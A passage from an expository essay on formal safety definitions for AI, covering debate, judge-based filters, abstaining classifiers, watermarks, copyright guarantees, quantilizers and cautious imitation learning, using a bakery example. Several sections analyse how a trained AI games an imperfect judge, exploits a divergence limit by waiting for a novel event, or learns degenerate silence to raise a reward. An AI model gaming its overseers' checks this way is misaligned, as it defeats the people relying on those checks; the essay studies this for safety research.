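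Now take the correctly labeled pictures and swap the labels one picture at a time, so that cats become "dog" and dogs become "cat". Each swap can change the probability that the AI gives a new picture its original label by at most 2ε. If it changed by more, an attacker could win the privacy game by showing the model a new picture and watching its answer. After *n* swaps the probability has therefore changed by at most 2*n*ε. But by then every label is reversed. If the training procedure doesn't care which word goes with which animal, an AI that used to be right with probability *p* now gives the original label with probability 1 − *p*. So

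*p* − (1 − *p*) ≤ 2*n*ε, which gives *p* ≤ ½ + *n*ε.

With 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, the AI can be right at most 60% of the time. With the negligible ε that cryptographers prefer, its accuracy is barely above 50%.

Villa and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't try to keep every training example private. Developers could protect only the confidential ones, for instance by removing them before training. But then someone has to specify which examples are confidential, which requires another predicate.

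### Splitting the predicate in two

Developers usually want an AI to be both helpful and harmless. Villa and colleagues write this as φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂, which is 1 only if both parts are, and propose a separate AI for each part. A "creative" AI proposes an answer that should satisfy φ₂. A "boring" AI then reads the answer and accepts it if it satisfies φ₁. If the boring AI rejects the answer, the user gets nothing.

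Their theorem is that if the two AIs are complete and secure for their own predicates, the combination is complete and secure for φ. If the boring AI gives the right verdict with probability *p*₁ and the creative AI satisfies φ₂ with probability *p*₂, then the whole system satisfies φ with probability

*p* ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

With 0.99 and 0.98, the system is right at least 97% of the time. The proof turns any attacker on the whole system into an attacker on one of its parts, without computing φ. If the theorem holds, a developer can improve or replace one part without reanalyzing the other, much as Canetti's theorem lets a designer swap in a new secure channel.

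The published proof is a sketch, and it seems to miss a case. Let φ₂ require the bakery's AI to deal with every invoice on the day it arrives, and let φ₁ forbid payments to accounts that aren't on the supplier list. The creative AI deals with every invoice by paying it at once, so *p*₂ = 1. The boring AI blocks exactly the payments to unlisted accounts, so *p*₁ = 1. The bound therefore implies that the system is perfect. But when an invoice arrives from an unlisted account, the creative AI tries to pay it, the boring AI stops the payment, and nobody deals with the invoice. The system has violated φ₂ although neither part made a mistake. The right response was to forward the invoice to the owner, but neither part was responsible for finding that response.

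We could repair the theorem by letting φ accept an empty answer. The bound is then correct, because a bad answer can reach the user only if the creative AI broke φ₂ or the boring AI wrongly accepted something. However, a system that never answered would also satisfy φ. We could instead require the creative AI to satisfy φ₁ most of the time as well, but then splitting the predicate saves less work.

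### Debate before a human judge

A person's judgment can specify the ideal instead of a predicate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AIs to argue against each other. Each states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty is the best way to win, but they treat this as an empirical question whose answer might depend on the setting.

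A short debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. Alice must say how many there are in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob, the other AI, points to a wrong half, and Alice has to split it again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

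To state a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an efficient algorithm H. Alice wins on question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

that is, if she has an opening statement such that whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until H decides in her favor. They show that for any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, we can choose an H so that perfect play gives the right answer.

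In this theorem we choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas with people we have to take the judges as they are and want to know which questions they can settle. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". In their one experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels that the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The researchers could measure accuracy because somebody had already labeled every digit.

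The 2018 theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this requirement. It also made the missing ideal an explicit parameter by representing human judgment as an *oracle* O, a black box that answers yes or no to any question of a fixed length. Theorems such as IP = PSPACE become false when a computation can consult an arbitrary black box, but two competing provers can still convince a weak verifier.

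In their definition, A argues that the answer to a question is yes, B argues that it is no, and a verifier V decides. The protocol has two thresholds, *c* above ½ and *s* below ½:

- If the answer is yes, V accepts with probability at least *c*, whatever B's side does.
- If the answer is no, V accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever A's side does.

The honest debater must do this in limited time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. If working out the answer takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps and the verifier on the order of S log T. The verifier asks the human only a constant number of questions, however large T is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract. The debaters would narrow their dispute so that a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences. The human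 takes part only during training. Once the AI is in use, users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw.

The "right" answer here is the one that a very long and careful process of human judgment would reach, and the theorem provides a quick way to find it. The theorem holds for every O. If the bakery's owner serves as O and wrongly believes that a flour mill can never go bankrupt, debate will efficiently produce the payment plan that follows from her mistake.

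Even so, judging one step is much easier than judging a whole plan, which could help a lot whenever people judge the steps well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it a key limitation that the AIs must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could check through careful analysis. In the flood example, two debaters might narrow a month of payments down to whether wages should come before the mill, but that was already the hard question.

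Honest debaters may also lose for reasons unrelated to the judge's values. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that a debater with the wrong answer can build a long, complicated argument that the honest debater can't rebut briefly. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another protocol, prover-estimator debate, to avoid such obfuscation. A better protocol can help the honest side make its case, but it can't correct a judge who gives the wrong answer to a clear question.

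Experiments have produced mixed results on how much debate helps. A 2023 study found that debate made people more accurate on questions about a short story, which an earlier study by Parrish and colleagues had not found. The 2023 researchers attributed the difference partly to longer debates and to letting the judge ask questions.

### Blanks that someone can fill

The parameter can sometimes be a program that judges answers. For the self-proving models in Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's lecture, it is a *verifier*, which checks the proof supplied with each answer.

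Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 210 and 45 is 15, and gives the equation 5 × 45 − 210 = 15 as proof. The verifier checks the arithmetic and checks that 15 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 210 and 45 must also divide 5 × 45 − 210, so no common divisor can be larger than 15. A wrong answer can't pass this check however the model was trained, so the guarantee holds for each answer, not just on average. The developer still has to measure how often the model gives an answer that passes.

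The bakery's owner could use a verifier to check that each payment matches an order and a delivery note, but not whether the AI was right to pay the mill first.

In MAGIQ, the system for AI agents by Avizheh and colleagues, users set the parameters, which are limits on an agent's contacts and messages. MAGIQ's ideal functionalities also guarantee that messages between two agents stay private and arrive unaltered and in order, and that anyone can trace a message to the agent that sent it and to that agent's user.

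The system can also enforce its message limit against a dishonest agent. If the owner allows ten messages, the agent starts with a secret value and applies a one-way function to it ten times, and the owner signs the last result. With each message, the agent must reveal the previous value in the chain, which the recipient checks by applying the function. After ten messages the agent has no values left, and it can't start a new chain without another signature. This works as long as at least one of the two agents is honest. If an attacker controls both, Avizheh and colleagues guarantee nothing about their messages to each other.

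None of this covers how well an agent behaves, though evidence of who sent each message might well discourage abuse. Avizheh and colleagues consider a case where a malicious agent gets an innocent one to help write attack code, and the innocent agent needs to show where the request came from.

### Answer correctly or abstain

Goldwasser and others found in 2020 that they could avoid having to define which changes an attacker may make to an input by changing what they asked of the AI. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, illustrates the problem with a stop sign that an attacker wants an image classifier to misread. Researchers used to limit the attacker to tiny changes in the pixels, but real attackers can put stickers on the sign or change the lighting. But with no limit, the attacker could repaint the sign as a yield sign, and the classifier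 would be right not to call it a stop sign. The natural limit is that the sign must remain the same object, but nobody has managed to define this.

The 2020 defense sets no such limit. The attacker may submit anything, but the AI may say that it doesn't know. For a small number δ, the defense must meet two conditions:

- On ordinary inputs, it abstains with probability at most δ.
- On the attacker's inputs, it answers correctly or abstains with probability at least 1 − δ.

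The repainted sign is no longer a problem, because "yield" is the correct answer for it. Both conditions are needed, since an AI that always abstained would satisfy the second.

In this defense, the AI searches for two rules that agree on all the training examples but disagree on the new input, and it abstains if it finds them. Suppose a supplier's genuine invoices are always below some amount and forged ones are above it, but the AI doesn't know the amount. Among its training examples, every invoice up to $800 was genuine and every invoice from $1,200 was forged, so any cutoff between the two fits. A new invoice for $1,000 would be forged if the cutoff were $900 but genuine if it were $1,100, so the AI abstains. An invoice for $500 is genuine under every cutoff that fits, so the AI classifies it as genuine.

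When it does answer, it is right, no matter how the attacker chose the input. The true rule is one of the rules that fit the examples, so if all of these rules give the same answer, that answer is correct.

The claim that the AI rarely abstains is harder to prove. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that with enough examples, any two rules that fit them all will also agree on nearly all ordinary inputs. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with *d*/δ, where *d* (the VC dimension) is the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. But their argument is a sketch, and it doesn't work for every set of rules. Suppose the candidates are "every invoice is genuine" and, for each possible invoice, "every invoice is genuine except this one". Here *d* is only 1, and any two rules disagree on at most two invoices. Yet after seeing only genuine invoices, the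 AI would abstain on every new one, because one remaining rule labels it a forgery and the others label it genuine. The argument needs a further condition on the rules, or a different way of deciding when to abstain.

This defense still assumes that every input has a true label. But nobody has to write down the rule that determines the labels, so this parameter is easier to supply than φ. The developer needs correctly labeled examples and a set of candidate rules that includes the true one.

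Whether an invoice is forged is a matter of fact, so both may be available. In the flood, the owner, the staff and the mill would label the same examples differently. Even if they all deferred to the owner, her choices in ordinary months would be consistent with many different rules for what to do in a flood. The AI would then abstain, which might be sensible, but the bills would go unpaid in the meantime.

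These lecture notes also cover the theorem about filters that use little compute. It too leaves the ideal as a parameter, requiring only that the set of harmful prompts be neither too large nor too small.

### When the judge makes mistakes

In practice, whoever fills the blank will put in a judge that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a judge rejects at most 1% of an AI's outputs and gives the wrong verdict on at most 2%. A bad output is either one that the judge rejects or one that it wrongly accepts, so

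Pr[bad output] ≤ Pr[the judge rejects] + Pr[the judge is wrong] ≤ 1% + 2% = 3%.

This guarantee is useful, and it doesn't require us to define "bad", only to assume that a definition exists. An imperfect judge seems good enough.

But the 2% has to hold for the outputs the AI actually produces. In a test on 10,000 outputs, the judge might rightly reject 100 and wrongly accept 200, for a total of 300 bad outputs, or 3%. The developer then trains the AI to get the judge's approval. The AI learns to avoid the kinds of output the judge rejects and to produce more of the kind the judge wrongly accepts. After training, the judge might reject only 20 outputs in 10,000 but wrongly accept 2,000. The rejection rate has fallen from 1% to 0.2%, which looks like progress, while the share of bad outputs has risen from 3% to about 20%.

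The inequality still holds after training, but the judge's error rate is now 20%, and the developer would have to measure the rate again to learn this. Measuring it requires someone who can identify bad outputs more reliably than the judge.

The theorem about the creative and the boring AI avoids this problem only by assuming more. The boring AI's *p*₁ has to hold whichever efficient algorithm picks the cases, so 98% accuracy on a test sample doesn't make *p*₁ equal to 0.98. A developer would have to show that no efficient search could find cases on which the boring AI does worse. That is a much stronger claim, and proving it is close to the problem the filter was meant to solve.

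People who work with parametric definitions can reply that the definitions are meant to isolate what is left unspecified. The remaining tasks are narrower than "define good behavior". For debate, researchers need to find out whether people can reliably judge a single step chosen by a skilled debater. For a filter, they need to know how its error rate changes as an AI optimizes against it. For abstention, they need a set of rules that includes the true one. Researchers can run experiments on the first two today, using questions with known answers.

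This reply seems right about tasks like forged invoices, where an expert with enough time could specify the ideal. It is weaker for the flood, where specifying the ideal is nearly the whole problem and the theorem covers only the rest.

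## Can a guarantee relative to a known system do without an ideal?

Firms hire bookkeepers even though nobody has written down what a perfect bookkeeper would do. They know roughly how often bookkeepers make mistakes and what the mistakes cost, and they accept that. Similarly, a *relative definition* limits how much worse a machine may be than a *baseline*, meaning a known system, person or probability distribution.

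The definition of zero-knowledge proofs was an early step toward relative definitions, since it compares what a verifier learns with what he could have produced alone. Cryptographers later adopted them for privacy and for hiding how programs work, after finding that they couldn't achieve their first ideal in either case.

### Privacy

A statistical agency wants to publish facts about a population without exposing anyone in it. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. This requirement resembles semantic security, with the published statistics in place of the ciphertext.

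In 2006 Cynthia Dwork published a proof that no useful database can achieve this goal. In her example, an attacker knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once a survey publishes the average, he can work out her height, even if she never took part in the survey. In the general proof, the attacker starts with a secret in a form he can decode only by using some fact that users learn from the database. Encryption avoids this problem because an eavesdropper should learn nothing from a ciphertext, whereas a database's users should learn something, and any of them may be the attacker.

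*Differential privacy*, which Dwork and three colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a different comparison. The baseline is the same database without the woman's record. Let T be the procedure that turns a database into published results, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. T is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

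Pr[T(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) is in E].

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If the woman would have a 1% chance of losing her insurance without taking part in the survey, taking part can raise it to at most about 1.105%. Nobody has to specify which harms count, because the inequality holds for every set of results and therefore for whatever people do with them.

One way to achieve this is to have each person answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 52.5% and falsely with probability 47.5%, a ratio of 1.105. A single answer reveals almost nothing, but with a million answers the agency can estimate the true share of yeses to within a percentage point or two.

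Differential privacy guarantees less than Dalenius wanted. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a known smoker more, and the definition doesn't count this as a breach because it would have happened without his record. The guarantee also weakens with each study a person joins. If she joins 100 studies with ε = 0.1 each, the simplest combined guarantee has ε = 10, which allows her participation to change the probability of a given set of results by a factor of up to about 22,000.

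### Hiding how a program works

A company may want to release a program that people can run without being able to extract a secret it contains, such as a key. Cryptographers call rewriting a program for this purpose obfuscation. The natural ideal is that anyone who holds the rewritten program learns no more than someone who can only give inputs to the original and read its outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined this ideal precisely, using a simulator, and proved that no method can achieve it for every program.

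The proof by Barak and his colleagues uses two programs. The first contains two long random strings, *a* and *b*, and outputs *b* if its input is *a* and 0 otherwise. The second runs any program it is given on *a* and outputs 1 if the result is *b*. Anyone who has both programs in rewritten form can run the second on the first and get 1, because rewriting doesn't change what a program computes. Someone with two locked boxes has no program text to use as input, so he would have to guess *a* to tell the first box from one that always outputs 0. The proof then combines the two programs into one that anyone with its text can identify by running it on that text.

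The same paper proposed *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which compares two programs with each other rather than with the locked box. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart.

This leaves open what an obfuscated program hides. If every program of the same length that does the same job reveals a secret, the obfuscated one may reveal it too. But Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that the obfuscated program hides as much as any rewriting of the same length could. Suppose someone rewrites program P as Q, which is the same length but hides more. The obfuscated P is indistinguishable from the obfuscated Q, which anyone who has Q could produce. The obfuscated P therefore reveals nothing useful that Q doesn't. Cryptographers have since used this modest-looking definition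 to build public-key encryption and much else, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an obfuscator that meets it from assumptions that most experts find plausible.

For privacy and obfuscation, researchers could state the ideal precisely but gave it up because it was impossible to achieve. Alignment lacks a precise statement of the ideal, but a relative definition doesn't use the ideal, so it might help there too.

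### Watermarks that nobody can notice

AI companies may want to mark the text their models write so that they can recognize it later, without making the text worse. "Worse" would be hard to define directly, because the definition would have to say what makes a text good. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir avoided this in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) by using the unmarked model as the baseline. A watermark is *undetectable* if no efficient observer without the secret key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one with more than negligible advantage, however the observer chooses the prompts.

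Such a watermark is possible because language models choose words at random. Suppose a model gives "bread" a probability of 0.7 as the next word and "cake" 0.3. The computer normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "bread" if the number is below 0.7. The marked model instead computes the number from the key and the earlier text, using a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The company can recompute these numbers and check whether the words fit them better than they would by chance.

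If the numbers depended only on the last few words, a user could ask the same question many times and notice the same word choices recurring. Christ and her colleagues therefore let the model generate text normally until the text contains enough randomness, then compute the later numbers from that passage. An answer with only one likely wording, such as the name of France's capital, can't carry an undetectable mark.

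Under this definition, a watermark preserves every quality of the text that an efficient observer could test. If the unmarked model gives dangerous medical advice in 3 answers out of 1,000, so does the marked one, apart from a negligible difference. The guarantee does not improve the advice, but a watermark only has to leave the text as it was, so the unmarked model is a sufficient ideal for this task.

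### A model that never saw the book

Copyright needs a different baseline, because a model may have memorized the books it was trained on. To win a copyright case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition around access. For each protected work C, they take as the baseline a "safe" model that learned without C. A model *p* is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt *x*, every output *y* and every protected work C,

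*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(*y* | *x*).

Suppose the safe model would produce something substantially similar to a certain poem with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, by luck. With *k* = 20, the real model does so with probability at most 2⁻¹⁸⁰. This bound applies even though courts have no exact test for substantial similarity, because it holds for each output separately and therefore for any set of outputs that a court might consider similar.

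Vyas and colleagues also give a method for building such models. The developer splits the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For any work C, at least one of the two models, *q*₁ and *q*₂, has never seen it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = min{*q*₁(*y* | *x*), *q*₂(*y* | *x*)} / (1 − *d*).

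Here *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of outputs. If only one model has memorized an output, that output gets the other model's low probability. The rescaling multiplies this probability by 1/(1 − *d*), so *k* is at most −log₂(1 − *d*), which is one bit when *d* is ½.

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) showed that a model can satisfy this kind of guarantee and still let users copy its training data word for word. His first example uses the method of combining two models. Suppose the training procedure stores each work under a description of its ideas, and the resulting model returns the work whenever somebody types that description. For one poem's description, one half-model returns the poem with probability 1, while the other would write it with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0 for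 every other text, so after rescaling, the combined model returns the poem with certainty. The formula for *k* remains correct, but it allows 200 bits for this prompt, which is no protection. Copyright protects a work's wording but not its ideas, so a user could type the description innocently and would get no warning.

Requiring a small *k* for every prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because users can ask more than once. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, and the real model answers prompt number *i* with the *i*th bit of its training data. The safe model gives the right bit half the time and the real model always does, so *k* is only 1, but a user can recover a million-bit book with a million prompts. With a smaller *k*, she just needs more prompts. If *k* = 0.1, the model could give the right bit about 53.6% of the time, and by asking for each bit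 2,700 times and taking the majority answer, she would get that bit right with probability above 99.9%.

Cohen calls a training procedure *tainted* if some fixed user, who knows a work's ideas but not its wording, can extract protected material from any training set. Such a user can't be at fault, since she can't have known the contents of every possible training set. Near access-freeness fails to exclude tainted procedures, so Cohen proposes a definition that covers everything a user does with a model:

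1. Imagine a *clean room*, where the model has learned from the same data without the protected work C or anything derived from it.
2. A user is β-blameless if, whichever work has been removed and whatever else she knows, she would copy it or any other protected work missing from the data with probability at most β.
3. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies protected work in reality with probability at most κ.

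He proves that differential privacy is enough, as long as no protected work has left its mark on more than one item in the training data. Removing a work from the data then changes at most one record, so it changes the probability that a user copies that work by at most a factor of e^ε. Adding this up over the N protected works behind the data, plus β for all others, gives

κ = (N·e^ε + 1)·β.

The formula sums over N works, so a large N requires a very small β. If N is 200,000, ε is 5, and someone writing a wedding toast accepts a 10% risk of copying, β must be about 3 in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million for this example, which seems to be a slip.) He conjectures that a conscientious user could reach a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the toast needs a β near the lowest he thinks possible. With 20,000 works and ε = 1, a β of one in a billion gives a risk of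 about one in 18,000, which most people would accept. Cohen thinks that suitable data sets of tens of thousands of items are feasible, which is enough to adjust an existing model but not to train a large one from scratch.

Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, beyond his belief that he could and the fact that people do so every day. It seems reasonable to leave this part of his guarantee unproven, since it is a claim about ordinary people's behavior and using it doesn't require a definition of originality.

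### The best twentieth of what a bookkeeper would do

A similar bound works for an AI that takes actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the design, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor called a *quantilizer*. The designer supplies a utility function, which scores actions but may be wrong, and a baseline distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a human bookkeeper would take each one. The AI ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the baseline probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

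Let P be the resulting distribution. The AI has discarded all but a fraction *q* of the baseline, so it has to scale up the rest by 1/*q*, and no action becomes more likely than that:

P(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the true cost of an action, which nobody needs to know but which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

E_P[*c*] ≤ (1/*q*) · E_γ[*c*].

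If a bookkeeper's mistakes cost an average of $2 per decision and *q* is 0.05, the AI's mistakes cost at most $40 per decision on average. The average can reach that limit. Suppose one in 1,000 of the bookkeeper's decisions sends $2,000 to a fraudster, and the AI's faulty score ranks these decisions highest. They make up one in 50 of the highest-scoring 5%, so the AI loses $2,000 one time in 50, or $40 on average. An AI that always took the highest-scoring action would lose $2,000 every time.

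No other rule does better with so little information. Suppose all we know about the true cost is that the baseline's average is $2. Any single action might then account for the whole cost. To keep the average from exceeding $40 in every case, the AI can't make any action more than 20 times as likely as the baseline does. The highest-scoring policy within this limit gives the best actions 20 times their usual probability until the total reaches 1, which is what the quantilizer does. A commenter in *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work. It suits cases where people can easily specify a policy they know to be safe but can't say much about the true costs.

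This can handle the bakery's flood without an ideal. A human bookkeeper would do something sensible most of the time, and the AI would choose among the things she might do. It might pay the mill when the owner would have preferred to pay wages, but so might the bookkeeper, and owners accept that risk when they hire one.

Companies that train language models already use a softer version of the same idea. They reward a model for good answers and penalize it for moving away from a base model that has only learned to predict text. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances the two. If π₀ is the base model, R(*y*) the reward for an answer, and λ the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

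π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(R(*y*)/λ).

An answer that was impossible under the base model stays impossible, and λ limits how much more likely any other answer can become. With rewards between 0 and 1, a λ of ⅓ lets an answer become up to about 20 times as likely, the same limit as the quantilizer's. A λ of 0.05 raises that limit to about 485 million times.

### Long sequences

The factor of 20 applies to a single choice, and MIRI's announcement warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a fraud might take ten steps, such as adding a supplier, raising its limit and approving an invoice, each of which the bookkeeper has a 5% chance of taking for innocent reasons. If her choices are independent, she completes all ten by accident with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. An AI that picks from the best 5% at every step can complete the fraud every time if its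 score favors each step. Each step is then at most 20 times as likely as it was with the bookkeeper, but the whole fraud is 20¹⁰ times as likely.

The solution is to apply the rule once, to a whole month's plan. The factor is then 20 for the month, so the fraud remains very improbable, but the AI becomes much less useful. Suppose a month has 100 decisions and the bookkeeper gets each one right with probability 0.9. She averages 90 correct decisions a month, and the best 5% of her months average about 96. An AI that could choose separately at each step might get all 100 right. Applying the rule to a whole year would allow even less improvement per decision.

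For a moderate *q*, a developer with a good model of the bookkeeper could approximate a quantilizer by generating 1,000 plans, keeping the 50 that score best, and choosing one of them at random. The difficulty is getting the model. One participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Learning the baseline by watching

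Nobody has written down the distribution of a bookkeeper's actions, so an AI has to learn it from examples, and small errors in what it learns can compound. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step in situations its teacher would have reached. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation it never saw in training and get every later step wrong. The bound on its errors over T steps therefore grows with T²·*e* rather than T·*e*.

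Michael Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a list of plausible models of the bookkeeper, and for each action it uses the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose three models remain, and they give these probabilities for a new invoice:

| | Pay now | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
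| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The imitator pays the invoice with probability 0.7, holds it with probability 0.1, and asks the bookkeeper with the remaining probability of 0.2. It asks less often as the models' predictions converge.

If the true model of the bookkeeper is on the list, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than she would, so it never does anything on its own that she would never do. The true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the probability the imitator gave that model at the start and α sets how unlikely a model must be before the imitator drops it. With *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this bound is 99%.

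The guarantee is much weaker for things the bookkeeper would do very rarely. With those settings, two possible actions and 1,000 decisions, the theorem's bound on the probability of such an event is below 100% only if the probability that she would cause it is less than about one in 10 to the power 7 million. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that their proof is roundabout and that they don't know whether a better bound exists. Their simulation went far better than the theorem guarantees. The imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped looking right. Over 20 runs of about 12,300 requests each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

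The simulation was favorable because the true model was on the list from the start. The theorem also requires this, and the three researchers concede that the requirement is often unrealistic for a real person. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough, but leave the proof to others.

### Staying close to an imitator

Most language models are ordinary imitators that don't ask for help. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a capable AI close to such an imitator may not keep it close to the people the imitator was imitating. The paper measures closeness with the KL divergence, which is the average evidence the AI's actions give that they didn't come from the imitator. If the AI always takes an action that the imitator takes with probability *p*, the divergence is ln(1/*p*).

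Suppose the bookkeeper would never pay a stranger. An imitator trained on 1,000 invoices she handled might still give such a payment a probability of 0.1%, because that many examples can't rule it out. An AI that always pays the stranger then has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the bookkeeper. A limit of 10 on the divergence from the imitator would therefore allow this AI.

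The problem is worst in new situations. Suppose one hypothesis is that the bookkeeper pays bills normally until the bakery floods, then does whatever gets the highest rating. If the bakery has never flooded, this fits her record as well as the truth does. It also takes only a few more words to state, so an open-minded imitator has to give it some weight. An AI that seeks a high rating can wait for the flood and then act on that hypothesis, which adds a small, one-time amount to its divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favors short ones. The added divergence depends on the length of the description of the new event and the AI's goal, but not on how much the imitator has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and it does so extremely slowly.

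The human baseline handled the flood well because a real bookkeeper would do something sensible. We can't assume the same of the learned copy, because it was never trained on how she acts in a flood.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training a language model to play a teacher in a conversation. They rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and limited its total divergence from the base model over the conversation to 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which each earned a neutral 0.5 and were short enough that more of them fitted into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once both sides had fallen silent, the base model was also likely to produce silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's conversations better 88.7% of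 the time. With a limit of 10, the change was milder, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still rated the base model's conversations better 84.7% of the time.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to behavior the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this, and suggest that the base model overestimated the chance because silence is such a simple pattern. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, and a teacher's rudeness is not a catastrophic outcome. But the experiment shows how an AI can stay within a fixed limit on divergence and still behave very differently from the people its base model imitates.

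The researchers propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one. Its probabilities are never higher than the bookkeeper's, so an AI that stays close to it must stay at least as close to her. The AI would have to stop and ask whenever the plausible models disagreed, as they probably would in the flood. The bookkeeper could then answer, if someone can reach her. No one has a practical version of this imitator for language models, and the researchers are reluctant to substitute a handful of models where a catastrophe is possible.

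### Is the baseline good enough?

All these guarantees allow some multiple of the baseline's failures, so someone has to know that those failures are small. The bakery can check its records for common mistakes, but the records may not include rare disasters. Suppose one decision in 100,000 would cost the bakery $500,000 and bankrupt it. This raises the average cost of a decision from $2 to $7, and the quantilizer's limit to $140. But there is an 82% chance that a record of 20,000 decisions contains no such disaster, in which case the owner would still estimate the average cost at $2.

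*when to use quantilization* offers a partial defense. A teacher writing a score for an AI may forget some failures, but she is unlikely to forget the mistakes she often makes herself. The score should then cover the common mistakes and miss only those that are rare under the baseline, which the quantilizer limits. The post adds that nobody can guarantee good performance without some assumption like this. The defense is convincing for mistakes people notice, but less so for harms that everyone commits without seeing them as harms.

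A safe baseline may also stop being safe when many machines copy it. MIRI's example of a dangerous goal is making money on the stock market without caring whether this causes a crash. One trader who sells in a panic does little damage. If 10,000 AIs with the same baseline and the same score all sell at once, the market could crash even if each AI is acting as a human trader might. The cost of an action in the quantilizer's formula would have to take the other AIs into account, and records of individual human traders don't contain that information.

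The baseline may also be too weak. Suppose we want an AI to design a drug, and a human chemist's plan would succeed one time in a million. For the AI to succeed reliably, *q* has to be about one in a million, even if its score is perfect. The limit on the expected cost is then a million times the chemist's, so if her plans cause an average of $2 in harm, the guarantee allows $2 million. This might be acceptable for a drug that cures cancer, but the factor grows just as fast for a task where the baseline's failures could kill people. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this limitation, and say that their approach produces AI somewhat better than people, not the best possible performance.

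Defenders of relative guarantees can reply that an AI somewhat better than people would be very valuable, and that it could then serve as the next baseline. Each stage would need only a modest factor. But the factors multiply here too, and after five stages with a factor of 20 each, the guarantee allows 3.2 million times the original harm. To avoid this, developers could measure the harm that each new AI causes and use the measured figure as the next baseline. This seems workable for paying invoices, where an accountant can check the books afterwards and find what went wrong. For a drug design that no chemist understands, developers would first need someone who can recognize the harm.

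## Do definitions of single safety properties add up to progress?

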